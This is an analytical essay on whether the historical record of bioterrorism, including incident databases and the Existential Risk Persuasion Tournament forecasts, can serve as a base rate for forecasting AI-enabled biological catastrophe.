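# Using the history of bioterrorism as a base rate in forecasts of AI-enabled biological catastrophe

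## What a base rate is and what biological attacks have happened

An AI-enabled biological catastrophe would be a deliberate mass killing by disease, carried out with substantial help from an AI system. Nobody is known to have carried one out. Governments, AI companies and researchers want to know how likely one is, and the history of bioterrorism is an obvious place to start. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) defines bioterrorism as the intentional release of a biological agent against civilians for political, religious or other ideological ends. Its history is short, and it has killed few people compared with terrorism using guns and bombs. Deciding how much weight to give that history in a forecast about AI depends partly on a few simple statistical ideas.

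### Base rates, reference classes and priors

A base rate is how often something has happened in a defined set of past cases or years, used as the starting point of a forecast. The set of cases is the reference class. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, about guessing whether a family called the Renzettis owns a pet. A superforecaster (a generalist with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) first looks up how many American households own a pet, about 62%, and only then considers the details they know about the family. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the first step the outside view and the second the inside view.

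Here American households are the reference class and 62% is the base rate. The forecaster's prior is the probability she holds before she considers the evidence at hand. She will probably use 62%, but if she thinks the survey is out of date, she might start from 65%. Beck notes in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* that people often use "base rate" interchangeably with terms such as "reference class", "outside view" and "prior". It helps to distinguish these terms when forecasting bioterrorism, because a forecaster can accept that the historical count is accurate and still have reasons to choose a prior that differs from the base rate.

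Starting from the base rate matters most when an event is rare, because the base rate then largely determines the answer. Suppose (these figures are invented) that half of pet-owning households have a fenced garden, that a quarter of other households do, and that the Renzettis have one. Out of 100 households, 31 with pets and 9 or 10 without would have a fenced garden, so the probability that the Renzettis own a pet rises from 62% to about 77%. Now suppose the question is whether they own an unusual animal that 1 household in 100 keeps, and that the fence is just as informative as before. The probability rises from 1% to just under 2%. Someone who considered only the fence could not tell whether the probability was 77% or 2%.

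There is some evidence that people who use base rates forecast more accurately. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, studied the written reasons people gave for their forecasts in tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. One question from 2019 was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last known launch of that sort had been in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues trained a text classifier to detect reasoning like the second forecaster's and found that people who reasoned this way more often were also more accurate. The correlation was 0.32 in data from a tournament that ran from 2010 to 2015, higher than for anything else they measured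 in the text, and 0.18 among 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament.

Those numbers are modest. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, and it may arise because careful people are both more accurate and more inclined to look up frequencies. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training that covered reference classes, and the trained group did better, but the training also covered several other topics. Most of the questions resolved within a year or so, and a large share were about politics, where comparable past events are usually easy to find. Karvetski and colleagues concede that insight into an unusual decision maker will sometimes produce a better forecast than a comparison that mixes unlike cases.

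A forecaster also has to decide which cases are alike. The Renzettis are an American household, but they may also be a household with small children or one in a rented flat, and each class has its own rate of pet ownership. This is the reference class problem. As the essay *Multitudinous outside views* points out, the advice to begin with the rate of similar events assumes some prior idea of what makes events similar, and there is no clear way to judge that. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) counter the complaint that an unprecedented event can't have a probability by arguing that every event is unique in some way, and that whether it has precedents depends on how one draws the reference class. An AI-assisted pandemic has no precedents if the class is "AI-assisted pandemics", but quite a few if the class is "attempts by terrorists to use weapons they had not mastered".

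### What non-state attackers have done

In September and October 1984, members of a religious commune who followed the Indian guru Rajneesh carried out one of the largest bioterrorist attacks in American history. They contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning. According to *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999), they hoped to make enough voters ill to win a local election. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) reports 751 cases, most of them associated with ten restaurants. Nobody died. Epidemiologists traced the outbreak to the salad bars, but only a later criminal investigation showed that the contamination was deliberate. The case shows that a small group can make hundreds of people ill, but it is weaker evidence about mass killing because the group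 was trying to keep people away from the polls.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with considerable wealth and scientific expertise, wanted to kill on a large scale. By Tucker's count, it made ten attempts in the 1990s to release anthrax spores or botulinum toxin over urban targets, and all ten failed. The cult's best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, used a chemical, the nerve agent sarin, and killed 12 people.

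One other group that Tucker's project examined in detail, R.I.S.E., had ambitions on that scale. In 1972, this small circle of American college students wanted to kill off most of humanity and let a chosen few start again. They later narrowed the plan to the population of five states around Chicago. They gave up when other people discovered their bacterial cultures, and the two main plotters fled to Cuba. So the wish to kill enormous numbers of people with disease is at least half a century old, though few people seem to have acted on it.

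The deadliest bioterrorist attack on record is the anthrax letters of 2001, which were sent to journalists and Capitol Hill offices, killing five people and sickening 17 others. When the US Justice Department closed the case in 2010, it concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army medical researcher, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. No court tested that finding because Ivins had died in July 2008, in an apparent suicide as investigators were closing in on him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*. If the finding is right, the attacker was an expert. Manheim and Lewis (2022) list incidents with highly dangerous pathogens in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, and the letters are the only successful non-state attack on their list. They write that the attack was possible only because research had given the attacker access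 to samples, along with training and experience in handling them.

Since then a number of plots have involved ricin, which comes from castor beans. Ricin is a toxin, a poison made by a living thing, so many databases count it as biological, although it can't spread from person to person and so could never cause an epidemic. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers it, so the classification is a bit arbitrary. In 2003 a militant in Britain with links to al-Qaeda tried to produce ricin. In 2018 a Tunisian man in Cologne, whom German authorities identified as a supporter of Islamic State, tried to do the same.

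The most recent of these cases began in November 2025, when anti-terrorism police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor at a toll plaza with illegal weapons and castor oil in his car. They arrested two alleged accomplices the same day. India's National Investigation Agency has since charged all three with conspiring to carry out a mass poisoning in public places (News On AIR, *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot*, 2026). It also alleges that the doctor had turned his Hyderabad home into a secret laboratory (Rediff, *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case*, 2026). These allegations have not been proven at trial.

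Nobody in the British, German or Indian case used ricin on a victim. The plots are decent evidence that some extremists remain interested in biological weapons. They are much weaker evidence about whether such people could start an epidemic, partly because ricin can't cause one, and partly because we don't know what the plotters would have managed if the police had arrested them later.

### Why states need a separate count

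Japan's government carried out the worst biological attacks of the last century. During the Second World War, its biological warfare programme in occupied China experimented on prisoners and spread disease among Chinese civilians. *Emerging and re-emerging infectious diseases*, a review written for armed forces, attributes "numerous deaths" to the experiments alone. Historians disagree about the programme's total death toll, but it far exceeds that of any bioterrorist attack. Manheim and Lewis also list an anthrax outbreak in Rhodesia in the late 1970s as intentional. It infected thousands of people and killed at least 82. They caution that allegations of state use greatly outnumber known cases. Governments that break the treaty against biological weapons have a strong reason to hide it.

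A forecaster who put these cases in the same reference class as the Rajneeshees would get a much more alarming base rate, and probably a misleading one. A state can fund laboratories and staff for years without hiding from its own police, and it has an army to deliver the weapon. It also has to worry about retaliation, which a doomsday cult may not. Much of the concern about AI is about people without a state's resources, so the history of non-state attacks looks like the better match.

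The anthrax letters don't fit neatly on either side of this line. According to the official account, Ivins acted as a private individual but got his material and skill from a government's defensive research. If the question is what an outsider with no laboratory training could do, there is a case for excluding the letters, which would remove the deadliest attack from the class.

### The gap between the record and the forecasts

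No non-state biological attack on record has killed 1,000 people. The anthrax letters killed five. Tucker also looked at ordinary crimes, such as murder and extortion, and found that criminal attacks with biological agents killed 29 people from 1960 to early 1999. Forecasts of AI-enabled catastrophe typically concern events that kill 100,000 or more, at least 20,000 times the toll of the letters. The historical base rate of such attacks is zero. The forecast must be above zero, because natural epidemics have killed on that scale many times and at least two groups have wanted to imitate them, but the record doesn't show how far above.

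The attacks in the record may not be small versions of the event that forecasters have in mind. Anthrax, botulinum toxin and ricin harm the people exposed to them but, for practical purposes, don't spread from person to person. A biological attack that killed 100,000 people would most likely be an epidemic, in which victims infect others. If that is a different kind of event, counting the smaller attacks more carefully won't help much in forecasting it.

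Aum Shinrikyo, a rich cult with its own scientists, attempted ten biological attacks and failed every time. Those failures suggest that such attacks are hard, but they are much weaker evidence than one failure each by ten groups would be. The same organisation made all ten attempts, with much the same people and presumably the same gaps in their knowledge.

In 1999, Tucker thought that few terrorist groups had the scientific and technical resources for a successful large-scale release. He expected future incidents to be mostly hoaxes and fairly small attacks such as food contamination. He also warned that the technical barriers to mass-casualty terrorism were eroding as useful technologies spread and former weapons scientists looked for work. Twenty-seven years later, the expectation of small attacks has held up well. The warning is harder to assess, because the barriers can fall a long way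 before anyone carries out a mass-casualty attack. It shows at least that people were predicting worse attacks well before modern AI existed.

The historical record comes from a world in which few people had the skills for a biological attack, and AI may change that. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of Aum Shinrikyo, on part of the difficulty: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." Researchers use the word uplift for how much more a person can do with AI than without it. If the uplift is small, perhaps because a chatbot can't pass on the feel that Danzig described, the past remains a fair guide. If AI can stand in for much of the missing expertise, more people become capable of a serious attempt even if no more of them want to make one. The old frequencies would then describe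 a smaller and less capable set of potential attackers than forecasters now have to consider.

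## Defining the event to be forecast

To work out a base rate, a forecaster needs to know which past events count. The phrase "AI-enabled biological catastrophe" leaves this open, so the definition has to specify how many people must die, whether the attacker can be a government, whether a laboratory accident qualifies, which years to include, and whether a failed attempt counts. Depending on these choices, the same history can contain a dozen events or none.

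The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, shows how much the definition of the event matters. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, asked the same people differently worded questions about biological events and had them write down their reasoning. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, though it adds that they aren't necessarily correct. None of the biological questions was specifically about AI, and the tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the answers mostly reflect what people thought about biological risk before chatbots became part of the debate.

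### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who had earned the label in a 2015 study or had come near the top of later short-range tournaments. The other 80 were experts on various threats to humanity, including 14 who specialised in biological risk. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that eight of those 14 were graduate students, four were policy researchers and two were medical doctors, and that some held more than one role.

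Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, says in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024) that his team spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" for anything from annoyance to human extinction. He says that people who start from different definitions can't even disagree properly.

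The forecasters went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Each team also kept a shared page setting out the best argument for its median forecast, the arguments for going higher or lower, and the points on which its members couldn't agree. These pages are the main evidence on how the forecasters used base rates.

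Participants could earn money by persuading others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. The format may have been part of the reason. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded.

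### Attacks that kill 1,000 and attacks that kill 100,000

Four of the questions were about how many times someone would use a biological weapon by 2050. For both states and non-state actors, one question set the threshold at 1,000 deaths and another at 100,000. The table gives the median forecasts from the final stage, alongside Williams's count of cases since 1900.

| Type of attack | Past cases | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
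|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state, at least 1,000 deaths | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| State, at least 1,000 deaths | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Non-state, at least 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0.038 | 0 |
| State, at least 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

The forecasts are expected numbers of events, which are easy to misread as probabilities. The difference hardly matters for small numbers, since an expected 0.038 attacks means roughly a 4% chance of one. But if attacks happened independently and at a steady rate, an expected one attack would mean only about a 63% chance of at least one, and an expected two attacks would mean about 86%.

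At the lower threshold, these forecasts are far above the historical record. The median superforecaster expected one non-state attack at least 200 times as deadly as the anthrax letters within 28 years, and the median biorisk expert expected two. For states, a historical rate of one case per century would give about 0.28 cases in 28 years. The superforecasters' forecast was roughly three and a half times that, and the experts' was five times. The four years since without a known non-state attack on that scale are only weak evidence against the forecasts, because even a steady rate of two attacks in 28 years would leave about a 75% chance of none in the first four.

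The historical count is zero for both non-state questions. Yet the superforecasters' median fell from 1 to 0.038, a factor of about 26, when the threshold rose from 1,000 deaths to 100,000. The count can't explain that difference, so the forecasters must have drawn on something else, such as how difficult they thought it would be to kill so many people, or the fact that larger events are rarer in other kinds of violence.

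The experts' median of zero at 100,000 deaths is odd, because in another part of the tournament the median biorisk expert gave a 10.25% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, around 80 million people, within a five-year period by 2100. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other. The second question runs 50 years longer and includes accidents, and different experts may have answered each question, since most of the biological ones were optional. Williams suggests that some people may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates of particular causes, or that the experts had in mind something the narrower questions missed, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself. The experts may also have answered in whole numbers, as people tend to do when asked "how many?" Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of one attack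 should answer 0.2, but might round it to zero.

### Which past cases the teams counted

The teams disagreed about what belonged in the base rate. Some forecasters wanted to count only confirmed, successful uses of a biological weapon. Others wanted to include attempts and suspected uses, or even cases in which attackers might have used such a weapon if they could have obtained one. Most ended up counting only events that would have made the answer to the forecasting question "yes" had they happened during the forecast period. This gave them a base rate of zero for most of the bioweapon questions.

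This rule has a good deal going for it. It keeps the count tied to the thing being forecast, and nobody has to decide how many failed attempts are worth one success. But it also discards information. Aum Shinrikyo's ten failed attempts count for nothing under this rule. A world in which a rich cult had tried and failed would have the same base rate as one in which nobody had ever been interested. A forecaster who includes the attempts gets a count above zero, but then needs a second number, the chance that an attempt succeeds on the required scale, and the record says very little about that. (Estimating a probability from zero events is a separate problem, with its own methods.)

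The exception was state use at 1,000 deaths, where teams usually started above zero because of Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War. Some teams went further back, to the colonial use of smallpox against Indigenous peoples in America and Australia, or to the 1346 siege of the Crimean port of Caffa, when the attacking army is said to have thrown plague victims' bodies over the walls.

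Going back that far adds cases, but it also adds centuries in which nothing similar is known to have happened. Suppose Japan and Caffa are the only two cases. Counting from 1900 to 2022 gives one case in 122 years, or about 0.8% a year. Counting from 1346 gives two cases in 676 years, or about 0.3% a year. Counting from 1946, on the grounds that the modern world began after the war, gives no cases. A forecaster could defend any of these starting points, and people who already have a view about the risk may find it easy to pick one that supports it. Records from the 14th century are also so thin that an attack with 1,000 deaths could easily be missing.

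A forecaster also has to decide what counts as a single event. Williams treats Japan's use of biological weapons against China as one instance, but it was a campaign with many separate releases. In Ningbo, plague-infected fleas started an outbreak that killed 112 of the 165 people who caught the disease. On its own, that attack would fall well below the threshold of 1,000 deaths. A forecaster who counts each release separately would need each one's death toll, and might find several qualifying events or none.

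Williams writes that no suspected use of a biological weapon has killed 100,000 people, the higher threshold. The Nautilus Institute's *Asia Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence* puts deaths from Japan's use of these weapons in the field as high as several hundred thousand. If that is right, and the whole campaign counts as one event, the base rate for state attacks at this threshold is no longer zero. Caffa could also count if the siege brought the Black Death to Europe, but according to several sources Williams cites, it probably made little difference. The zero in the fourth row of the table therefore depends on a disputed estimate and on how attacks are grouped. The zeros for non-state actors are much more secure, because no candidate comes anywhere near either threshold.

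### Accidents and uncertain causes

A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can kill as many people as one released deliberately, but an escape provides little information about terrorists. The tournament had a separate question on how many laboratory escapes would kill more than 1,000 people by 2050, and the median forecasts were 0.68 for superforecasters and 0.5 for biorisk experts.

Because people may never agree on where an outbreak came from, the organisers chose to ask a panel of experts, for every event in which a pathogen kills at least 1,000 people, how likely it is that the pathogen escaped from a laboratory. If the panel says 30%, the outbreak counts as 0.3 of an event. This rule is sensible, but the count can change when opinions change, even if nothing new has happened. Covid-19 killed millions of people and its origin is still disputed, so if the question's wording includes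 accidents, the historical count depends heavily on how likely one thinks it is that Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later work uses similarly broad definitions. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* defines the event as a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also counts an outbreak that causes $1 trillion in damage, however few people it kills. Either definition could suit a government deciding how much to spend on pandemic defences. But quoting the resulting probability as the risk of bioterrorism overstates that risk, because the probability also covers accidents.

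### Natural pathogens, where there is something to count

The tournament also asked about pathogens that nobody had engineered. To count, an epidemic had to kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. Covid-19 fell well short of that threshold, but a few historical epidemics plausibly met it, so the teams could estimate a base rate from them. Their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, depending on which centuries and epidemics they included, and the most common were 0.3% to 0.35%.

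Several teams worked out what this would mean by 2100. If the chance of such an epidemic is 0.3% each year, the chance of avoiding one for 78 years in a row is 0.997^78, or about 79%. The chance of at least one epidemic is therefore about 21%, or 24% if the annual chance is 0.35%. The teams' own figures were about 20% to 24%.

The final median forecasts were much lower, at 3.63% for the superforecasters and 8.14% for the biorisk experts. These are equivalent to annual rates of about 0.05% and 0.11%, so the superforecasters had cut the usual base rate by a factor of about seven and the experts by a factor of about three.

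Most of the reasons the forecasters gave were about medicine. Antibiotics, vaccines and disease surveillance didn't exist during the worst epidemics, and people are now in better general health. One team pointed out that many of the worst epidemics happened when a disease reached a population that had never been exposed to it, as smallpox did in the Americas. Travel has now connected nearly everyone, so that can't easily happen again with an existing disease, and an epidemic on that scale would need a new one. Forecasters also mentioned factors that could raise the risk, including faster travel, ageing populations, and changes in climate and land use that may bring people into contact with new pathogens.

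These are good reasons to go below the historical rate, but they help much less in deciding how far below. Williams notes that the teams often listed considerations without saying how they weighed against each other, and none of the arguments explains why the factor should be seven rather than two or twenty. For biological weapons, the record was mostly zero, and forecasters went above it because they expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to create. Some of them doubted that anyone would want to, given that guns and bombs are cheaper and easier to aim. In both cases forecasters started from the base rate and then adjusted it mainly on a judgement about technology.

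### Engineered pathogens, catastrophe and extinction

The questions with the highest thresholds were about catastrophe, meaning the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The organisers left these questions out of the main tournament because they worried that debating how an engineered pathogen might kill so many people would help someone plan an attack. Participants instead answered them in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving written reasons.

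In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100 was 0.8%, and the biorisk experts' was 3%. For extinction, the medians were 0.01% and 1%. The groups differed by a factor of about four on catastrophe and a hundred on extinction. No past case is direct evidence on either question. The groups probably disagree more about extinction because they have different beliefs about what happens after the first 800 million deaths, such as whether isolated groups would survive, but nobody can check this without the forecasters' written reasons.

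The experts' numbers warrant particular caution because only seven of the 14 biorisk experts completed the second survey, compared with 73 of the 89 superforecasters. The median of seven answers is the fourth-highest, so the 1% figure could be one person's forecast.

The experts' median is also a poor guide to what biosecurity specialists in general believe. The organisers recruited some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk and through a forum for effective altruism, a movement that takes such risks seriously. In the comments under its biorisk summary, the Forecasting Research Institute says it would expect these experts to be more worried than, for example, people at a global health security conference. A commenter under the institute's announcement quotes a passage from the full report saying that about 42% of the experts across all fields had attended an effective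 altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, since people who think a risk is large have good reason to study it.

The way people express very small probabilities also seems to affect their estimates. The institute also surveyed members of the public about extinction. According to another comment under the announcement, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that tournament participants were probably less susceptible, since the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would matter for a forecast of 0.01%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody really knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely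 events.

The tournament's track record so far also doesn't help much in choosing between the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at the first 38 questions to resolve, some of which were about bioweapons. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried they were about the long run. The typical individual also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. The institute explains that the rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. Its success is therefore only limited support for relying on the historical record, since such a rule can be right about a rare event for years and still miss it when it happens.

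Older estimates of extinction-level biological risk are even harder to compare. Williams lists several, including the philosopher Toby Ord's 3.3% and 0.17% from the forecasting site Metaculus. Ord's number is for an existential catastrophe by 2120, which can include disasters that people survive. Metaculus's is for a fall of more than 95% in the world's population by 2100. The tournament's figures, with natural and engineered pathogens combined, were 1.01% for biorisk experts and 0.012% for superforecasters. People were answering different questions, which explains some of the spread between these numbers, though some must reflect real disagreement.

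### One record under four wordings

The table below applies four wordings of the event to the same short record, from 1930 to October 2026. The record includes Japan's wartime attacks (counted as one campaign), the anthrax outbreak in Rhodesia that killed at least 82 people, the Rajneeshees' contamination of salad bars, Aum Shinrikyo's ten attempted releases, the anthrax letters, and Covid-19 (as a possible laboratory accident). It is illustrative and leaves out many smaller cases.

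| Wording of the question | Count | What would change the count |
|---|---|---|
| A non-state actor deliberately releases a pathogen or toxin and kills at least 100,000 people | 0 | Lowering the threshold to 1,000 deaths still gives 0 |
| People cause an outbreak, by accident or on purpose, that kills at least 100,000 | Between 0 and 1 | The count is the probability that Covid-19 came from a laboratory; the Nautilus Institute's highest estimate for Japan would add 1 |
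| Any actor, including a state, deliberately kills at least 1,000 people with a biological weapon | 1 | Starting the record in 1946 gives 0 |
| A non-state actor uses or tries to use a biological weapon, whatever the result | 12 | Counting each attacker once gives 3; requiring that somebody fell ill gives 2 |

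## Counting attacks, plots, hoaxes and attempts nobody saw

Forecasters normally take their count of past biological attacks from a database that somebody else compiled. The totals in these databases differ widely, mostly because their compilers made different decisions about what to record. Part of the problem is that an "incident" is any recorded event, whether an attack, a plot or a hoax. An attack is the use or attempted use of an agent. A plot is a plan, or an attempt to acquire an agent, that stopped short of use. A hoax is a false claim or threat with no agent present. Each of these can be one row in a database, and the headline total usually counts every row.

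### The main datasets

Tucker and his colleagues at the Monterey Institute collected 415 incidents from 1960 to January 1999 that involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials. The incidents included ordinary crimes and state-sponsored assassinations as well as terrorism. The researchers coded each terrorist case as one of six types, from conspiring to acquire an agent to using one, with hoaxes and pranks as a separate type. Biological agents came up in 66 criminal events and 55 terrorist ones. Tucker dropped 22 of the 55 from his analysis because they lacked key details, and many of the remaining 33 were hoaxes.

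*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) covers only biological agents, but over the whole 20th century. By the February 2001 revision of this working paper, Carus had examined 269 cases in which terrorists, criminals or covert state agents had allegedly used, acquired, threatened to use or taken an interest in such an agent. He treated a case as confirmed if an authoritative source such as a government document supported it, or if at least two apparently independent unofficial sources did. Anthrax hoaxes needed only one source. Setting aside 20 allegations about states, he confirmed 180 of the other 249 cases. The 180 included 137 threats or hoaxes and only 21 cases in which someone acquired and used an agent. Sixteen of the 21 were criminal cases and five were terrorist ones.

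Two of those five are the Rajneeshees and Aum Shinrikyo. A third is Dark Harvest, which dumped anthrax-contaminated soil at a British military research centre to protest about the state of the island the soil apparently came from. Carus also includes members of the Mau Mau independence movement in Kenya, who apparently poisoned livestock with a plant toxin, and the Polish resistance in the Second World War. He could verify human illness only in the Rajneeshees' case.

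*Bioterrorism* (Ciottone, Sabeti and Tin, 2022) reports 33 attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, found by searching the Global Terrorism Database, which covers terrorism with every kind of weapon. According to UIA, which publishes an online encyclopedia of world problems, these attacks caused 9 deaths and 806 injuries, and 21 of them took place in the United States. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) warns that such databases may omit plots that the police foiled or the plotters abandoned.

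START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains a database that includes plots. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports that it holds 593 CBRN events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. About 132 of the 593 events involved a biological agent, but only 28 of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks did. According to Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*, an event must be intentional and involve actual, planned or threatened violence, and the attacker must operate independently of any state. An attacker who receives materials or training from a state still qualifies if the state doesn't direct the operation. The database excludes purely criminal events.

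| Dataset | Period | What it includes | Total | Biological part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker (Monterey) | 1960 to January 1999 | CBRN terrorism, crime and state assassinations, including hoaxes | 415 | 55 terrorist events, 66 criminal |
| Carus | 1900 to 2000 | Biological cases only, including threats and hoaxes | 269 alleged, 180 confirmed outside the state cases | 21 confirmed uses, 5 of them by terrorists |
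| Ciottone and colleagues (Global Terrorism Database) | 1970 to 2019 | Terrorist attacks | 33 | 33 |
| Binder (START) | 1990 to 2024 | CBRN plots, threats and attacks by non-state groups and individuals with an ideological motive | 593 | About 132 events, 28 of them attacks |

Tucker's count of 33 terrorist cases matches the count of 33 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database only by coincidence. Tucker's list stops in January 1999 and includes many hoaxes, while the database lists attacks and covers another two decades.

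Dividing each count by the years it covers gives base rates that differ by a factor of more than 70. Carus's five terrorist users in a century come to about 0.05 a year, the Global Terrorism Database gives about 0.7, and the 132 biological events in START's database give about 3.8. Each is a defensible answer to some version of "how often does bioterrorism happen?" *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites published estimates from 0.35 to 3.5 a year for biological crime and terrorism together, and uses one incident a year with up to tens of deaths. That looks generous, since the paper draws on a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone.

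### Fewer events since 2000

Tucker and Carus both wrote at the end of a decade in which the number of cases had risen sharply. Of Carus's 180 confirmed cases, 153 dated from the 1990s. A forecast that extended this trend into the new century would have been badly wrong. Binder finds that ideologically motivated CBRN events rose quickly in the early 1990s but have generally declined since about 2000, with exceptions such as 2005 and 2014 to 2017. The last year with more than ten events of any type was 2017.

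In about 13 years of data since 2011, every biological attack or attempted attack that START recorded involved only toxins, which cannot start an epidemic.

A handful of organisations account for much of the unevenness in the decline. Binder attributes one surge in CBRN attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, another to al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and a third to its successor, Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. Since 2021, every attack in the database has taken place in Ukraine or Russia. The count seems to depend more on the activity of a few groups than on a steady rate at which people around the world independently take up unconventional weapons, and the next such group could raise it again within a year or two.

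START's researchers used only public sources and interviewed nobody involved in the investigations, which strongly affects where the events appear to happen. A companion database covers 541 individual users and would-be users of CBRN weapons, and 35% of them operated in the United States. Binder thinks this is most likely because American courts publish more than courts elsewhere. The main database lists 24 events in China over 35 years, and 22 of those came from a single group in 1998. It's hard to believe that a country that large had only two other events. Tin and colleagues make the same point about countries with weak news media or secretive governments. A "global" rate from these data is closer to a rate for countries with open courts and an active press.

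The same problem may have exaggerated the rise in incidents in the 1990s. Carus relied heavily on full-text electronic searches, mostly of American publications, and he expected this to over-represent American incidents. The searches probably also favoured recent incidents, since a newspaper from 1995 was much more likely to be searchable than one from 1955.

### What hoaxes show about intent

The FBI used to investigate about a dozen CBRN cases a year. It opened 74 investigations in 1997 and 181 in 1998, and according to Tucker, 80% of them concerned hoaxes. The increase had a fairly clear trigger. In February 1998, police in Las Vegas arrested Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white supremacist groups, after he allegedly threatened to release anthrax. His anthrax turned out to be a harmless veterinary vaccine strain, but the story was widely reported, and a wave of anthrax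 threats followed. Similarly, a second series of poisonings involving the painkiller Tylenol set off a wave of chemical hoaxes in 1986.

If the 80% applied evenly, about 36 of the 1998 investigations were not hoaxes, which is still three times the old annual total. The increase may reflect more plotting, but the FBI may also have become quicker to open investigations, and an investigation can find nothing.

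A hoax requires little more than an envelope and a stamp. It shows that someone wanted to frighten people and knew that the word "anthrax" would do it, but not that they wanted anyone to die or could have obtained the real thing. In Carus's collection, extortion was the motive in 16 of the confirmed cases, usually with a food or grocery company as the target. As far as Carus could establish, only one of those extortionists had the means to carry out the threat. Removing threats and hoaxes reduces Carus's count from 180 cases to 43.

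Still, hoaxes have some value as evidence. The waves of 1986 and 1998 suggest that imitation can change a weapon's popularity within weeks. If even a small share of imitators are serious, several real attempts could follow a well-publicised attack in quick succession. Tucker found that actual uses of chemical and biological agents also rose abruptly in 1998. But 22 events from one group in China inflate START's total for that year, so the rise may have had little to do with imitation.

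### Plots that stopped short

Nearly half the events in START's database reached the attack stage, but only about a fifth of the biological ones did. In most of the remaining 104 or so biological events, people planned or attempted an attack but never used a biological agent. Some gave up, and police stopped others.

Foiled plots are hard to count because nobody knows how they would have ended. Treating every arrest as a prevented attack assumes that the plotters were competent, but Binder concludes that people in the database generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Leaving the arrests out would also be wrong, since some plotters might have carried out an attack with more time. Arrests also depend on how hard the police are looking. The number of plots that never became attacks rose fairly steadily until 2005, dropped sharply and then recovered twice, and Binder notes that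 these swings seem to coincide with stronger enforcement.

In START's database, all 22 events by anti-abortion extremists were attacks, compared with 70 of 199 by Islamists and 2 of 22 by the far right. It seems more likely that anti-abortion extremists dropped some plans nobody heard about than that they carried out every plan they made. Police have watched Islamists closely and announced the plots they found. A group's ratio of attacks to plots may therefore be lower partly because police watched it more closely.

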